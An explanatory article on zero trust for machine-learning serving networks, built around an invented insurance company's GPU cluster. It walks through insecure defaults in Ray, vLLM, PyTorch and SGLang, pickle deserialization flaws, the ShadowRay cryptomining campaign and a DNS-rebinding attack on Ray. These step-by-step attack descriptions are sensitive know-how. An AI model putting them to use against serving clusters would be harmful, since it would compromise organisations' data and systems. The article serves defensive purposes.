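# Zero trust architecture for machine-learning infrastructure and its limits in internal model-serving networks

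## Zero trust and the parts of a model-serving system

Zero trust architecture is a network design that requires every request for a resource, such as a file, database or running program, to pass a check of identity and permission, whatever network the request comes from. The idea was developed in corporate computing, where the user is typically an employee opening an application. It is harder to apply to machine-learning infrastructure (the servers, clusters and pipelines that train, store and run models), because one question to a large language model can set off traffic among several machines, nearly all of it between programs.

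### From the guarded edge to zero trust

Zero trust grew out of dissatisfaction with the perimeter model, in which an organisation concentrates its defences at the border between its own network and the internet, using firewalls to filter traffic. Anyone who logs in from inside the border gets access to a broad collection of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference text of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways this arrangement fails. First, the border has become hard to identify, since one organisation may run several internal networks, remote offices and cloud services, with staff working from home. Second, an attacker who gets past the border can move from the first compromised machine to others with little resistance. This is called lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest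 challenges for US federal agencies. They still credit firewalls with blocking attacks from the internet, but firewalls at the border help much less against an attack that starts inside.

These doubts predate the term "zero trust". The US Department of Defense and its Defense Information Systems Agency published a strategy called "black core", which shifted the focus from the edge of the network to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised "de-perimeterisation", the view that a location on the network should confer little trust and that one static defence cannot cover a large network. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the idea "zero trust" in a 2010 paper, where he argued that companies should treat internal traffic with the same suspicion as traffic from outside. Google then showed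 that a large company could work this way with its BeyondCorp programme, which Google engineers described in a series of articles from 2014. BeyondCorp let employees reach internal applications from any network through a proxy that checked both the person and the device. Most writing on zero trust still concerns people reaching applications.

NIST's text of August 2020 supplied a common vocabulary. Rose and colleagues define the aim as accurate access decisions for each request, with the least privilege the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Whoever makes the request is a "subject", and the word covers applications and other non-human requesters as well as people. They set out seven tenets, which in plain words are these:

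1. Every data store and computing service counts as a resource to protect. An organisation may also count staff-owned devices that can reach its systems.
2. Every connection needs encryption and proof of its source, including connections that start and end on the company's own network.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with no more rights than the task requires. Permission for one resource does not carry over to another.
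4. The rules take account of current facts as well as names: the software version on the requesting machine, the time, the location, past behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of its own machines, and may refuse a connection from one that lacks security updates or shows signs of intrusion.
6. The check comes before access and recurs during it, for example after a set time or when activity looks unusual.
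7. The organisation collects what it can about machines, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207) presents its tenets as an ideal and predicts that most organisations will combine zero trust with perimeter defences. The tenets don't cover anonymous public services, because a company cannot impose internal policies on outside users. They therefore fit a company's internal language model better than they fit a public chatbot.

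The tenets are loose about how often access must be checked, which matters for model serving. The definition requires a decision on each request, but the third tenet requires one only for each session, and Rose and colleagues allow that the check may have happened "sometime recently". Two machines that exchange messages many times a second, over a connection that stays open for weeks, could arguably satisfy the third tenet with a single check at the start. The sixth tenet would require that check to recur, but the organisation decides how often.

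### An invented company and its serving network

Fennick Mutual, an invented insurance company with 600 employees, runs its own language model to avoid sending claims files, which contain medical reports and bank details, to an outside provider. It downloaded a model with 400 billion weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and trained it further on past claims. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 800 gigabytes. Fennick has four machines, each with four 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs), so one machine has 320 gigabytes of GPU memory and all four have 1,280. Three machines would hold the model and leave 160 gigabytes for the working data of requests in progress. Fennick spreads the model over all four, which leaves 480 gigabytes and lets more employees use it at once.

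This arithmetic is why serving a large model takes several machines. A model server, the software that loads a model and answers requests to it, has to coordinate processes across them. One machine, the head node, keeps the queue of requests and assigns work. The others are workers, each of which holds a share of the weights, carries out the head node's instructions and passes on intermediate results. Including the supporting systems, Fennick's serving network has ten machines.

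| Component | What it does | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives requests from staff applications and forwards them to the model server | Access keys, usage limits, a record of who asked what |
| gpu-1 | Runs the model server and acts as head node | The request queue, prompts in plain text, a share of the weights, credentials for the weight store |
| gpu-2, gpu-3, gpu-4 | Act as workers | The remaining shares of the weights, intermediate results |
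| Registry | Lists the versions of the model and marks the one in use | Version records, pointers to files |
| Weight store | Supplies model files when the GPU machines start | Complete copies of the original and the retrained model |
| Notebook server | Lets four data scientists write and run code in a web browser | Code, samples of claims data, personal access keys |
| Tuning server | Runs the training pipeline, which retrains the model each month and files the result in the registry | Claims documents, write access to the registry and the weight store |
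| Monitoring server | Collects measurements and logs from the other nine machines | Logs, some with whole prompts and answers |

At first, Fennick protects these machines in the traditional way. A firewall separates the serving network from the internet, staff applications connect through the gateway, and any of the ten machines can connect to any other.

The GPU machines handle three kinds of connection. The user-facing interface accepts a prompt and returns text, and several hundred employees have a reason to use it, always through the gateway. The management interface lets an administrator load or remove a model, change settings, submit jobs and check the state of the cluster, and two people at Fennick need it. Worker traffic consists of the head node's instructions and the intermediate results, and only the four GPU machines need to exchange it. The fewer people who need a connection,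 the more damage an intruder could do through it. An intruder can get answers from the model through the user-facing interface and replace the model through the management interface. An intruder who can send instructions to a worker may be able to run programs on it, and much serving software accepts such instructions without authentication by default.

These interfaces often listen on different ports (numbered entrances) of the same machine. A firewall rule that lets a neighbour reach every port on gpu-1, rather than just one, therefore exposes all these interfaces.

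### One request, from the laptop to the workers

Suppose Fennick now adopts zero trust at the gateway and adds an eleventh machine, the policy server. In NIST's terms the policy server is the policy decision point, the component that decides whether a request may proceed. The gateway is the policy enforcement point, the component in the path of the request that lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point further into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. An employee in the claims department asks the model to summarise a file, and the following happens:

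1. The claims application on the employee's laptop contacts the gateway. It presents a token that identifies the employee and a certificate that identifies the laptop.
2. The gateway holds the request and sends the particulars to the policy server.
3. The policy engine verifies that the token and the certificate are genuine and still valid. It looks up the rule, which allows claims staff to send prompts to the model and nothing else. It also consults other sources: whether the laptop has current security updates, and whether anyone has reported an attack that involves it. Then it grants or denies the request and logs the decision.
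4. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator issues a credential for this session and instructs the gateway to open a path to the model server. If the answer is no, the gateway closes the connection and gpu-1 never receives anything.
5. The gateway forwards the prompt to gpu-1. The policy administrator can still withdraw the approval later, and the gateway then cuts the connection.
6. gpu-1 queues the prompt and sends instructions to gpu-2, gpu-3 and gpu-4. The four machines compute the answer piece by piece, and it travels back through the gateway to the laptop.

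Steps 2 to 4 run over a separate channel for decisions, which Rose and colleagues call the control plane. The prompt travels on the data plane, so the policy server can approve or deny a request without handling the medical report inside it. But anyone who took over the policy server could approve any request.

By step 6 the checks have stopped, and the workers act on instructions from gpu-1 because the messages arrive on the serving network, just as they did before Fennick bought the policy server. The workers are in the implicit trust zone, the area behind the last enforcement point where components accept each other's messages unchecked. Rose and colleagues compare it to the boarding area of an airport, where everyone counts as screened because they have passed through one security checkpoint. Rose and colleagues conclude that the zone should be as small as possible, because an enforcement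 point cannot apply policy to traffic past it.

Fennick's zone is fairly large because it includes all the machines behind the gateway, and the gateway is not the only way in. The data scientists log in to the notebook server, which exists to run whatever code they type, and from there they can connect directly to gpu-1 or the weight store without involving the policy server.

Fennick has built roughly what NIST calls the enclave model, in which one gateway stands in front of a whole group of resources. Rose and colleagues recommend it for older applications and data centres that cannot have a gateway for each resource, but they warn that the gateway may be unable to protect resources individually and that people may be able to see systems they have no right to use. To shrink the zone behind the gateway, Fennick would have to put more enforcement points in front of the weight store, the registry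 and each GPU machine, or inside the serving software. Each one needs rules and upkeep, and each check adds a small delay. Delays between these machines matter because they produce answers one word at a time, and NIST's stated goal includes keeping such delays to a minimum. Anyone who serves models therefore has to decide how far to shrink the zone, which the term "zero trust" does not specify.

### What an intruder would want there

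The weights are the most discussed target, since anyone who copies them can run the model. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, singles them out as a particularly critical component because they embody the computing power, data and engineering that went into training. The weights are less critical at Fennick than at a company that trains frontier models, because anyone can download the original model and a thief would gain only the retrained version. But that version may still reproduce passages from the claims files, and a competitor could use it.

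Prompts and documents are probably worth more to a criminal. They are in the memory of gpu-1, the logs on the monitoring server and the training data on the tuning server, and some contain bank details. Credentials come next. There is a key to the weight store on gpu-1, the tuning server can write to the registry, and the data scientists' keys may give access to systems outside the serving network. An intruder with the tuning server's rights could replace a model rather than steal it.

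An attacker may also want the sixteen GPUs themselves, to mine cryptocurrency or run somebody else's model at Fennick's expense. Or the attacker may want the serving network only as a foothold for breaking into the payment system without being noticed. The monitoring server is as useful for that as a GPU machine, because it has connections to everything and few people think about it.

### What official guidance asks for

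The 2024 guidance is still the closest fit for a company in Fennick's position. The NSA produced it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. The agencies mention zero trust twice, telling organisations to apply zero trust frameworks to the architecture and to adopt a zero trust "mindset", which means assuming that a breach is inevitable or has already occurred and therefore investing in detection and response. They do not explain how any of the seven tenets would apply to a model server.

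The concrete measures elsewhere in the guidance go further than its passages on zero trust. The NSA and its partners call for authentication and authorisation on every programming interface that an AI system exposes, and for encryption of data in transit. They also want administrators kept separate from users and working from specially secured machines. They are stricter about weights, which they want encrypted in storage, with the keys in a dedicated hardware device, the files in a vault or separate enclave, and access limited to a few privileged users under two-person control. At Fennick these measures would cover the gateway, the management interface and the weight store. The general advice on encryption and access control applies to traffic between the head node and the workers, but no measure is specific to it.

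More recent work has moved towards detail but does not yet provide it. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) aims to adapt NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, and the security of AI system components is one of its three focus areas. The preliminary draft drew more than 1,400 comments. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session on 5 May, commenters wanted more on zero trust, particularly access that lasts only as long as the task, segmentation, and trust boundaries between AI components and the infrastructure that supports them. The last of these is close to the gap at step 6.

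NIST offered three options: rely on its existing zero trust publications, add a short section, or work zero trust considerations into selected parts of the framework. It preferred the last, reasoning that advice is easier to act on when tied to a specific security outcome. Yet NIST mentioned AI agents (programs that use a model to take actions on their own) in all three of its questions to participants about zero trust, and did not mention model servers in any of them. NIST planned to release the next draft in 2026, but it did not appear to be public by early December.

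The other documents of 2026 also deal mostly with agents, but *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with CISA, the NSA and other partners, includes a warning that also applies to model serving. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale approval and, where environments are poorly separated, move from one to the next. The agencies give the example of a customer support agent that keeps relying on stored approvals after an attacker has compromised one of its components. A worker that accepts instructions over a connection opened weeks ago has much the same weakness. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) simply listed zero trust controls among the established preparations for incidents.

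This lack of detail reflects a considered view, held by ASD's ACSC and its partners, that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and belong under existing security frameworks. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST staff similarly told the May session that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for any other software. This view has considerable merit because the seven tenets already cover every computing service and every non-human requester. On a plain reading, gpu-2 is a resource and gpu-1 is a subject that should have to prove its identity. But an administrator has to work this out alone, and the available worked examples are of limited help. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide prepared with 24 collaborators, concentrates on staff and partners who need company resources from anywhere and on any device.

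Specific instructions are most likely to appear in NIST's "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists model weights and configuration settings among the components to protect. The project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. NIST has planned separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, AI development and agents. Fennick's language model would fall under the generative volume, but the most recent text NIST offers for review is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI.

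## Why model-serving software trusts its own network

Until NIST finishes its overlays, the serving software and its settings determine whether a worker checks who is sending it instructions. Several widely used packages turn these checks off by default or don't have them. Their developers mostly admit this and have reasons for it.

Suppose Fennick uses vLLM, an open-source model server, with Ray, an open-source system for running programs across many machines. Ray starts and manages vLLM's workers. vLLM also relies on PyTorch, a library that does much of the model's arithmetic and sends data between machines through its distributed package. The developers of all three tell users to keep these machines on a network that untrusted people can't reach.

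### What the developers assume

Ray's *Security* guide states that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, on any machine in the cluster, and it does not distinguish a training experiment from an intruder's tools. Anyone who can reach its dashboard, job-submission interface or client port can therefore run code on the cluster. Ray also has no access controls between developers who share a cluster, and the guide recommends separate clusters for workloads that need isolation from each other.

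PyTorch's developers acknowledge in their *Security Policy* that the distributed package has no authorisation or encryption, accepts connections from anywhere, and executes the work it receives without checks. Anyone with network access can run code with the rights of the user who started PyTorch. The developers give performance as the reason for leaving out authorisation and encryption.

vLLM inherits all this. In vLLM's *Security* guide, the developers describe traffic between machines as insecure by default. They also treat a whole Ray cluster as a single trust domain, which has a consequence that Fennick's administrators might not expect. One of vLLM's Ray-based launchers copies environment variables (settings that a program receives at start-up, often including passwords and keys) from the head node to every worker, apart from a short list of exceptions that an administrator can extend.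 If gpu-1 gets its key to the weight store in this way, gpu-2, gpu-3 and gpu-4 get the key too.

vLLM does offer an API key, a password that a program sends with each request. But the key protects only web addresses that begin with one of four prefixes. Through other addresses on the same port, anyone can get answers from the model, pause the server or change the weights without a key. The vLLM developers warn against relying on the key alone and recommend a proxy that passes only listed addresses. Fennick's gateway can do this for staff applications but not for the notebook server, which bypasses it.

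NVIDIA makes the same assumption for Triton, its general-purpose model server. In *Secure Deployment Considerations*, NVIDIA leaves security to whoever deploys Triton and expects a gateway to check requests, so that Triton handles "only trusted, validated requests". The document's further reading includes a guide to zero trust for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster. NVIDIA explains that in these designs Triton would sit inside the trusted internal network.

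Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for spreading a model over many machines, offers more protection. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* include instructions for optional mutual TLS on the path that carries requests to workers. Mutual TLS encrypts the connection and requires both sides to prove who they are with certificates. Many of Dynamo's internal control interfaces have no authentication, and NVIDIA tells customers that certificates do not replace network isolation.

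SGLang, another popular open-source model server, also had an open default. In October 2025, its *Environment Variables* page listed the default host address as 0.0.0.0, which makes the server listen on all network interfaces. A machine has one interface for each network it belongs to. If gpu-1 is on both a private network with the other GPU machines and Fennick's general serving network, software that listens on all interfaces accepts connections from both.

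### Why workers run what they receive

The simplest way for a head node to assign a task to a worker is to send it a function and the data to apply it to. The head node packs both into a string of bytes and sends them over an open connection, and the worker unpacks and runs them. This lets programmers create new tasks without changing the worker, which is much of Ray's appeal. Restricting the worker to a fixed list of commands would make it safer but less useful.

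Speed is the other reason. Suppose Fennick's model has 100 layers and the four machines exchange intermediate results twice per layer, a common arrangement. If the model produces one word per round, a 300-word summary takes 100 × 2 × 300 = 60,000 exchanges. If each exchange waited one millisecond for a decision from the policy server, the employee would wait an extra minute.

That rules out asking the policy server about every message, but the machines could still check certificates once, when they connect, which would add almost nothing to the 60,000 exchanges. Encryption adds overhead for as long as data is being sent, especially bulk data. NVIDIA's advice on Dynamo partly reflects this, since the company offers mutual TLS for requests but tells customers to keep the fast links for bulk transfers on the trusted network. Performance is therefore a good reason to skip some checks but a weak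 reason to skip them all.

### How reading a message can run a program

To send a Python object over a network, a program converts it to bytes and the receiver converts it back, a step called deserialization. Formats like JSON contain only data, such as text, numbers and lists. Python's own format, pickle, also stores instructions for rebuilding the object, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. These instructions let pickle handle nearly any object, and the receiver executes them as it reads.

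An attacker can write a pickle whose instructions start a program instead of rebuilding an object. The program runs before the receiver has an object to inspect, so inspecting it afterward is too late. If a model server unpickles whatever arrives at a socket (the endpoint of a network connection), anyone who can reach that socket can take control of the machine with the model server's rights.

Developers can prevent this by verifying the sender before unpickling, or by using a format that contains no instructions. Filtering out dangerous instructions is less reliable because the filter has to anticipate all of them. SGLang had such a filter, but its list of forbidden items was incomplete. In July 2026, CERT/CC disclosed a flaw that let an attacker get past the filter and run commands without logging in.

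### How the same mistake spread

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running applications, read the code of Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on Meta's Llama models. Llama Stack used a function from ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The socket required no authentication. Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024.

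Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. It named the pattern ShadowMQ and published the findings in November 2025. The documented copying starts with vLLM. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the note "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News traced the root cause to Meta's software, the first case Oligo found, but the evidence does not show that vLLM took the code from Meta. The two teams could easily have made the same mistake separately, because the function was convenient and had no prominent warning.

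Modular fixed the flaw by replacing pickle with msgpack, a compact data format. NVIDIA kept pickle but added to each message a code that only someone with a secret key can compute, so the receiver can reject a forged message before reading it. The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had not patched Sarathi-Serve and that SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

### Three flaws and their distance from the attacker

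Three pickle flaws from 2025 and 2026 show how much the risk depends on which network address a socket listens on. Each has a number in the public CVE catalogue and a severity score out of 10.

| Flaw | Affected software | Position an attacker needs | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM 0.6.5 up to, but not including, 0.8.5, with the Mooncake add-on | Any network that reaches the machine | 9.8 | Patch in 0.8.5 |
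| CVE-2025-30165 | vLLM 0.5.2 to 0.8.5.post1, older V0 engine, one model split across machines | The adjacent network, or control of the head node | 8.0 | No patch; the newer V1 engine is unaffected |
| CVE-2026-3059 | SGLang 0.5.5 to 0.5.9, with multimodal generation switched on | Any network that reaches the machine | 9.8 | Patch in 0.5.10 |

*CVE-2025-32444* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, attributes a flaw to sockets that listened on all interfaces, which made it more likely that an attacker could reach them. OSV's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) describes much the same weakness in SGLang, where a message broker unpickled data from anyone. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), the broker listened on all interfaces "without user awareness".

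In CVE-2025-30165, by contrast, each worker opens the connection to the head node and unpickles what comes back, so an attacker can't simply send it a message from outside. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), an intruder who has taken over the head node can use the flaw to take over every other machine in the deployment. An intruder elsewhere on the local network could instead redirect the worker's traffic to their own machine.

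Oligo Security lists this flaw as fixed, but according to the OSV entry, vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix it. They recommended a secure network instead, because the repair would have been fairly invasive, the V0 engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and they expected few users to split a model across machines in this way. Fennick's four-machine arrangement is the kind they expected to be uncommon, though the flaw would not affect it on the V1 engine.

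All three flaws have the highest rating for potential damage. CVE-2025-30165 has a lower overall score mainly because the attacker must be nearby on the network and already have some access. The lower score is reasonable for ranking threats from the internet, but zero trust assumes that an intruder is already nearby. The difference between 8.0 and 9.8 therefore matters little once an attacker has taken over Fennick's notebook server.

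CERT/CC reported more vulnerabilities in SGLang after the patch for CVE-2026-3059. In May 2026 it reported another socket that unpickled incoming data, in the scheduler for multimodal generation. This socket also listened on all interfaces by default. In July, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another in a backup system for models split into specialised parts. Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more flaws. One lets a remote attacker make a server with no API keys transmit all its model weights, without first running code on the server.

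None of these later flaws had a patch when CERT/CC published it. SGLang's maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but at the end of July SGLang still used pickle for internal messages by default.

### The dispute over Ray

The flaws in vLLM and SGLang were undisputed programming mistakes, but Ray's CVE-2023-48022 is contested. Anyone who can reach Ray's job-submission interface can use it to run any program without logging in. Security researchers and Ray's maintainers agree that the software works this way but disagree about who should prevent its misuse. The researchers call it a missing safeguard, while the maintainers called it intended design because they never meant Ray to run outside a strictly controlled network.

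The label "disputed" matters in practice because administrators usually deal with a vulnerability by installing the version that fixes it, and here no such version existed. The same thing happened with PyTorch. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) marks a deserialization flaw in PyTorch's distributed package as disputed because the behaviour is intended. The Debian operating system's *CVE-2024-48063* entry lists every release as vulnerable but labels the flaw a non-issue, because PyTorch's developers document the feature for internal communication only.

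Attackers were using the Ray flaw by late 2023. Oligo Security reported the first campaign, which it named ShadowRay, in March 2024. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials and data. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) call it the first known campaign against AI workloads. They are imprecise about its size, writing in one place that attackers had compromised thousands of servers and in another that thousands were exposed.

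The second campaign, which Lumelsky and Elbaz identified in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024, went roughly like this:

1. The attackers sent a small job to many Ray servers, telling each to contact an address that they were watching. Any server that made contact was one they could control.
2. They submitted larger jobs through the same interface. When a job failed, they read the error messages in Ray's own job history and corrected it.
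3. They used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every live machine in the cluster. They needed no second flaw for this lateral movement, because distributing programs is Ray's normal function.
4. They mined cryptocurrency with about 60% of the processors, to avoid attention, and concealed their use of the GPUs from Ray's monitoring. They also searched for cloud credentials and shut down rival miners.

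GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the attackers' account on 5 November. By 10 November, the attackers were operating from its competitor GitHub. When their files there came down a week later, they put up a replacement the same day.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes some honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and they confirmed a compromise for only an unspecified portion of the servers. Fennick's cluster would not be in the count because it sits behind a firewall. But an intruder on the notebook server could submit a job to gpu-1 as easily as an outsider could submit one to an exposed server, and the scheduler would then distribute it to the other three GPU machines.

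### A password for the whole cluster

Ray got built-in authentication in version 2.52.0. Saglam (2025), a manager at Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, introduced the feature in a blog post three days after Oligo Security published its account of the second campaign. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* acknowledges that Ray had until then "lacked a native, comparable mechanism" to the one that protected Anyscale's own services.

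An administrator sets Ray's authentication mode to "token" on every machine and gives each machine the same token, a long secret string. Ray's components attach the token to their messages, and the receiving component rejects any message whose token is missing or doesn't match its own copy. This check covers the dashboard, job submission and the internal services that control the cluster, but some traffic within a single machine is exempt.

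Ray's token authentication is still off by default, according to its documentation as of May 2026. The *Token Authentication* page lists two modes, "disabled" (the default) and "token". Saglam had called the feature "opt-out", which normally means on unless someone turns it off, but also wrote that it would become the default in future releases.

Fennick should turn on token authentication. An intruder on the notebook server could then no longer take over the GPU machines just by reaching gpu-1, unless the notebook server holds a copy of the token. But the token falls well short of NIST's tenets. It proves that the sender belongs to the cluster but doesn't identify the machine or person. An administrator and a worker present the same token, and both can do everything. The token is also static, so a stolen copy works until someone replaces the token across the cluster. The Ray developers present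 token authentication as an addition to network controls, not a substitute for them.

### Can the platform do it all?

Despite the 230,000 exposed servers, the maintainers have some good reasons to rely on network security. Ray is designed to run its users' code, so a patch that prevented this would remove its main function. The underlying platform (a company network, a cloud service or Kubernetes) already has accounts, certificates and firewalls, and building a separate identity system into every serving package would give developers more opportunities to make mistakes. A firewall can also block attacks on undiscovered flaws. For example, closing SGLang's internal ports in 2025 would have kept outsiders from reaching the broker involved in CVE-2026-3059 before anyone reported the flaw.

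Some vendors provide the isolation that the developers assume. Red Hat sells a platform that includes vLLM, and its products restrict vLLM machines to an isolated network by default. In *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), Red Hat rates a flaw in how vLLM machines share cached results as only moderate.

Without such a vendor, administrators have to rely on the software's settings, which can mislead them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM interface that could let attackers take control of a server. vLLM's developers intended administrators to confine it to a private network by specifying a private address, but PyTorch ignored that address by default and listened on all network interfaces. An administrator who followed the guide could still end up with an exposed port unless a separate firewall blocked it. Leaving security to the platform is much harder to defend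 when the software opens ports that the platform's administrators don't know about.

Even perfect isolation leaves machines such as Fennick's notebook server inside the boundary. The maintainers' advice does little against an intruder who gets in through a data scientist's account, although it helps against an outsider.

The better alternatives also don't look very hard to adopt. Meta and Modular replaced pickle, and NVIDIA added message authentication, without giving up distributed serving. vLLM's maintainers considered their own fix too invasive, but it was for an engine they were already phasing out. Serving software cannot isolate itself, as the maintainers say, but that is a poor reason to leave internal connections open by default.

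### How soon attackers follow

Administrators can rely on patches if attackers take months to exploit a new flaw, but the network has to protect unpatched servers if attackers take only days. These cases provide too little evidence to say how long attackers typically take.

Ray is the clearest case of real attacks, which began in the same year the flaw received its CVE number. The case offers little evidence about whether attackers exploit flaws faster than developers patch them, because no patch was coming. The second campaign was still spreading through the same flaw about two years after the first attacks.

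CVE-2026-3059 followed a more ordinary course. An Orca Security researcher found it, and when the company published its findings, SGLang's maintainers had not responded and no patch existed. The vulnerability became public on 12 March 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) includes an assessment from less than three hours later, in which CISA reported that a demonstration of the attack already existed and that attackers could automate it. CISA had no record of anyone using the attack, but an assessment made that early is almost no evidence about the following weeks. CERT/CC's last revision, on 7 April, lists version 0.5.10 as the fix, so users may have waited up to 26 days for a patch while a working demonstration was available.

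When the May and July SGLang flaws were published, CERT/CC could recommend only workarounds: restricting access to the server, segmenting the network, and in some cases disabling pickle or unused interfaces.

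## How outsiders reach model servers meant to be internal

CERT/CC's recommended workarounds for SGLang, like most developers' advice on serving software, depend on keeping outsiders off the internal network. Outsiders can still reach it in several ways. Some servers accept connections from more networks than their owners realise, and some cloud firewall rules and tunnels allow connections from anywhere on the internet. An employee's browser or a company's web application can pass an attacker's requests to machines the attacker can't reach directly. An attacker can also take over a laptop, notebook server or build system that already has access.

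### Servers that listen on every network

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, shows how a private server becomes public by accident. It has no login, and according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), its maintainers don't plan to add one. This matters little at first, because Ollama normally listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The trouble starts when someone wants to use the model from another computer:

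1. The owner changes one setting, the listening address, to 0.0.0.0 (all interfaces).
2. The other computer connects, and the owner considers the job done.
3. If the machine also has a public internet address and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can now connect too.

The owner wanted to share the model with one office and assumed that the setting would give no one else access. Ollama requires no login by default, but someone has to deliberately change its configuration to give it a public address, as SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026) points out. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) conflate the two in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* when they describe Ollama as public by default.

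The same setting exposes other programs. ComfyUI is a tool for building image-generation workflows, and Hou and colleagues studied public ComfyUI servers that gave strangers details of their hardware and start-up options. About 41% listened on all interfaces without a login. The rest were also reachable, so their owners had probably either specified a public address or set up forwarding of outside requests to a private one.

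### Cloud rules and tunnels

A cloud provider puts a configurable firewall in front of each machine it rents out, with rules for which addresses can connect and on which ports. Suppose Fennick rents a cloud machine for a week to test a new model and links it to the serving network so that it can copy files from the weight store. An engineer working from home can't connect, so she changes the rule to accept any address, meaning to change it back later. The test succeeds and everyone forgets the rule. Fennick's own firewall is as strict as before, but outsiders can now bypass it by entering the serving network through the cloud machine.

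A tunnel gets around the firewall without changing any rule. A program on the internal machine opens an outgoing connection to a relay company, which publishes a web address and sends whatever arrives there back through that connection. Companies usually block incoming connections but allow most outgoing ones, so requests from outside can still reach the machine through the tunnel. Developers use tunnels to show unfinished work to clients or colleagues, and Gradio, a toolkit for model demonstrations, can create one with a single option.

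### A browser that carries the attack inside

CVE-2025-62593 let a website attack Ray through a developer's browser, without an open port or a tunnel. Developers often run Ray on their own laptops, where it listens on the loopback address. Outsiders couldn't reach its job-submission interface directly, but a browser on the same laptop could, and browsers run code from the websites they visit. As in the older dispute over Ray, anyone who could reach that interface could run programs through it.

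Browsers have a defence against this called the same-origin policy, which largely confines a script on a web page to exchanging data with the site it came from. However, the browser identifies a site by its name, not by its numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses, and each translation has an expiry time chosen by whoever controls the name. In DNS rebinding, as *Web Application Weakness Ontology Based on Vulnerability Data* (2022) describes it, the attacker waits for the translation to expire and then supplies a different address for the same name. Against Ray, the attack went like this:

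1. A developer with Ray running opened a malicious page, or an ordinary page that displayed the attacker's advertisement. The browser looked up the attacker's site and loaded a script from it.
2. The translation expired. When the browser looked up the name again, the attacker's DNS server answered with the developer's own loopback address.
3. The script sent a request to what was, by name, still its own site. The browser allowed the request and delivered it to Ray.
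4. Ray checked the User-Agent header, a label with which a program identifies itself, and rejected any request whose label began with "Mozilla", as those of all common browsers do. The script had already replaced the label.
5. Ray accepted the job and ran the attacker's commands on the laptop.

The developer didn't have to click on anything after the page loaded. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

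OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the fuller advisory, reproduces a code comment in which Ray's developers had called the check "very weak" but reasoned that a script in a browser can't change the label. The web standard lets scripts change it, and Firefox and Safari follow the standard. A bug in Chrome prevents the change, which protected Chrome users. A researcher at Oligo Security had suspected that scripts could get past the check, and another researcher, then at the security company Socket, combined such a bypass with DNS rebinding to make a working attack.

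### Why a private address gave no protection

A private address normally protects a server because outsiders cannot connect to it. In this attack, the laptop opens an ordinary outgoing connection to fetch a web page, and the browser then sends the harmful request to Ray on the same laptop, so Fennick's firewall would have no incoming connection to block.

The target can also be on a different machine from the browser, because the attacker's DNS server can return any address, including a private one elsewhere in the company. According to OSV, an attacker could use the browser to reach Ray servers inside a private corporate network. Suppose Fennick's firewall lets its two administrators open Ray's dashboard on gpu-1 from their laptops. If gpu-1 ran an old version of Ray and one administrator visited a malicious page in Firefox, the page's script could submit a job to gpu-1 and so reach all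 four GPU machines. The attacker would have to guess gpu-1's address, but a script can try many. Fennick could make this harder by configuring its own DNS server to discard outside answers that contain private addresses.

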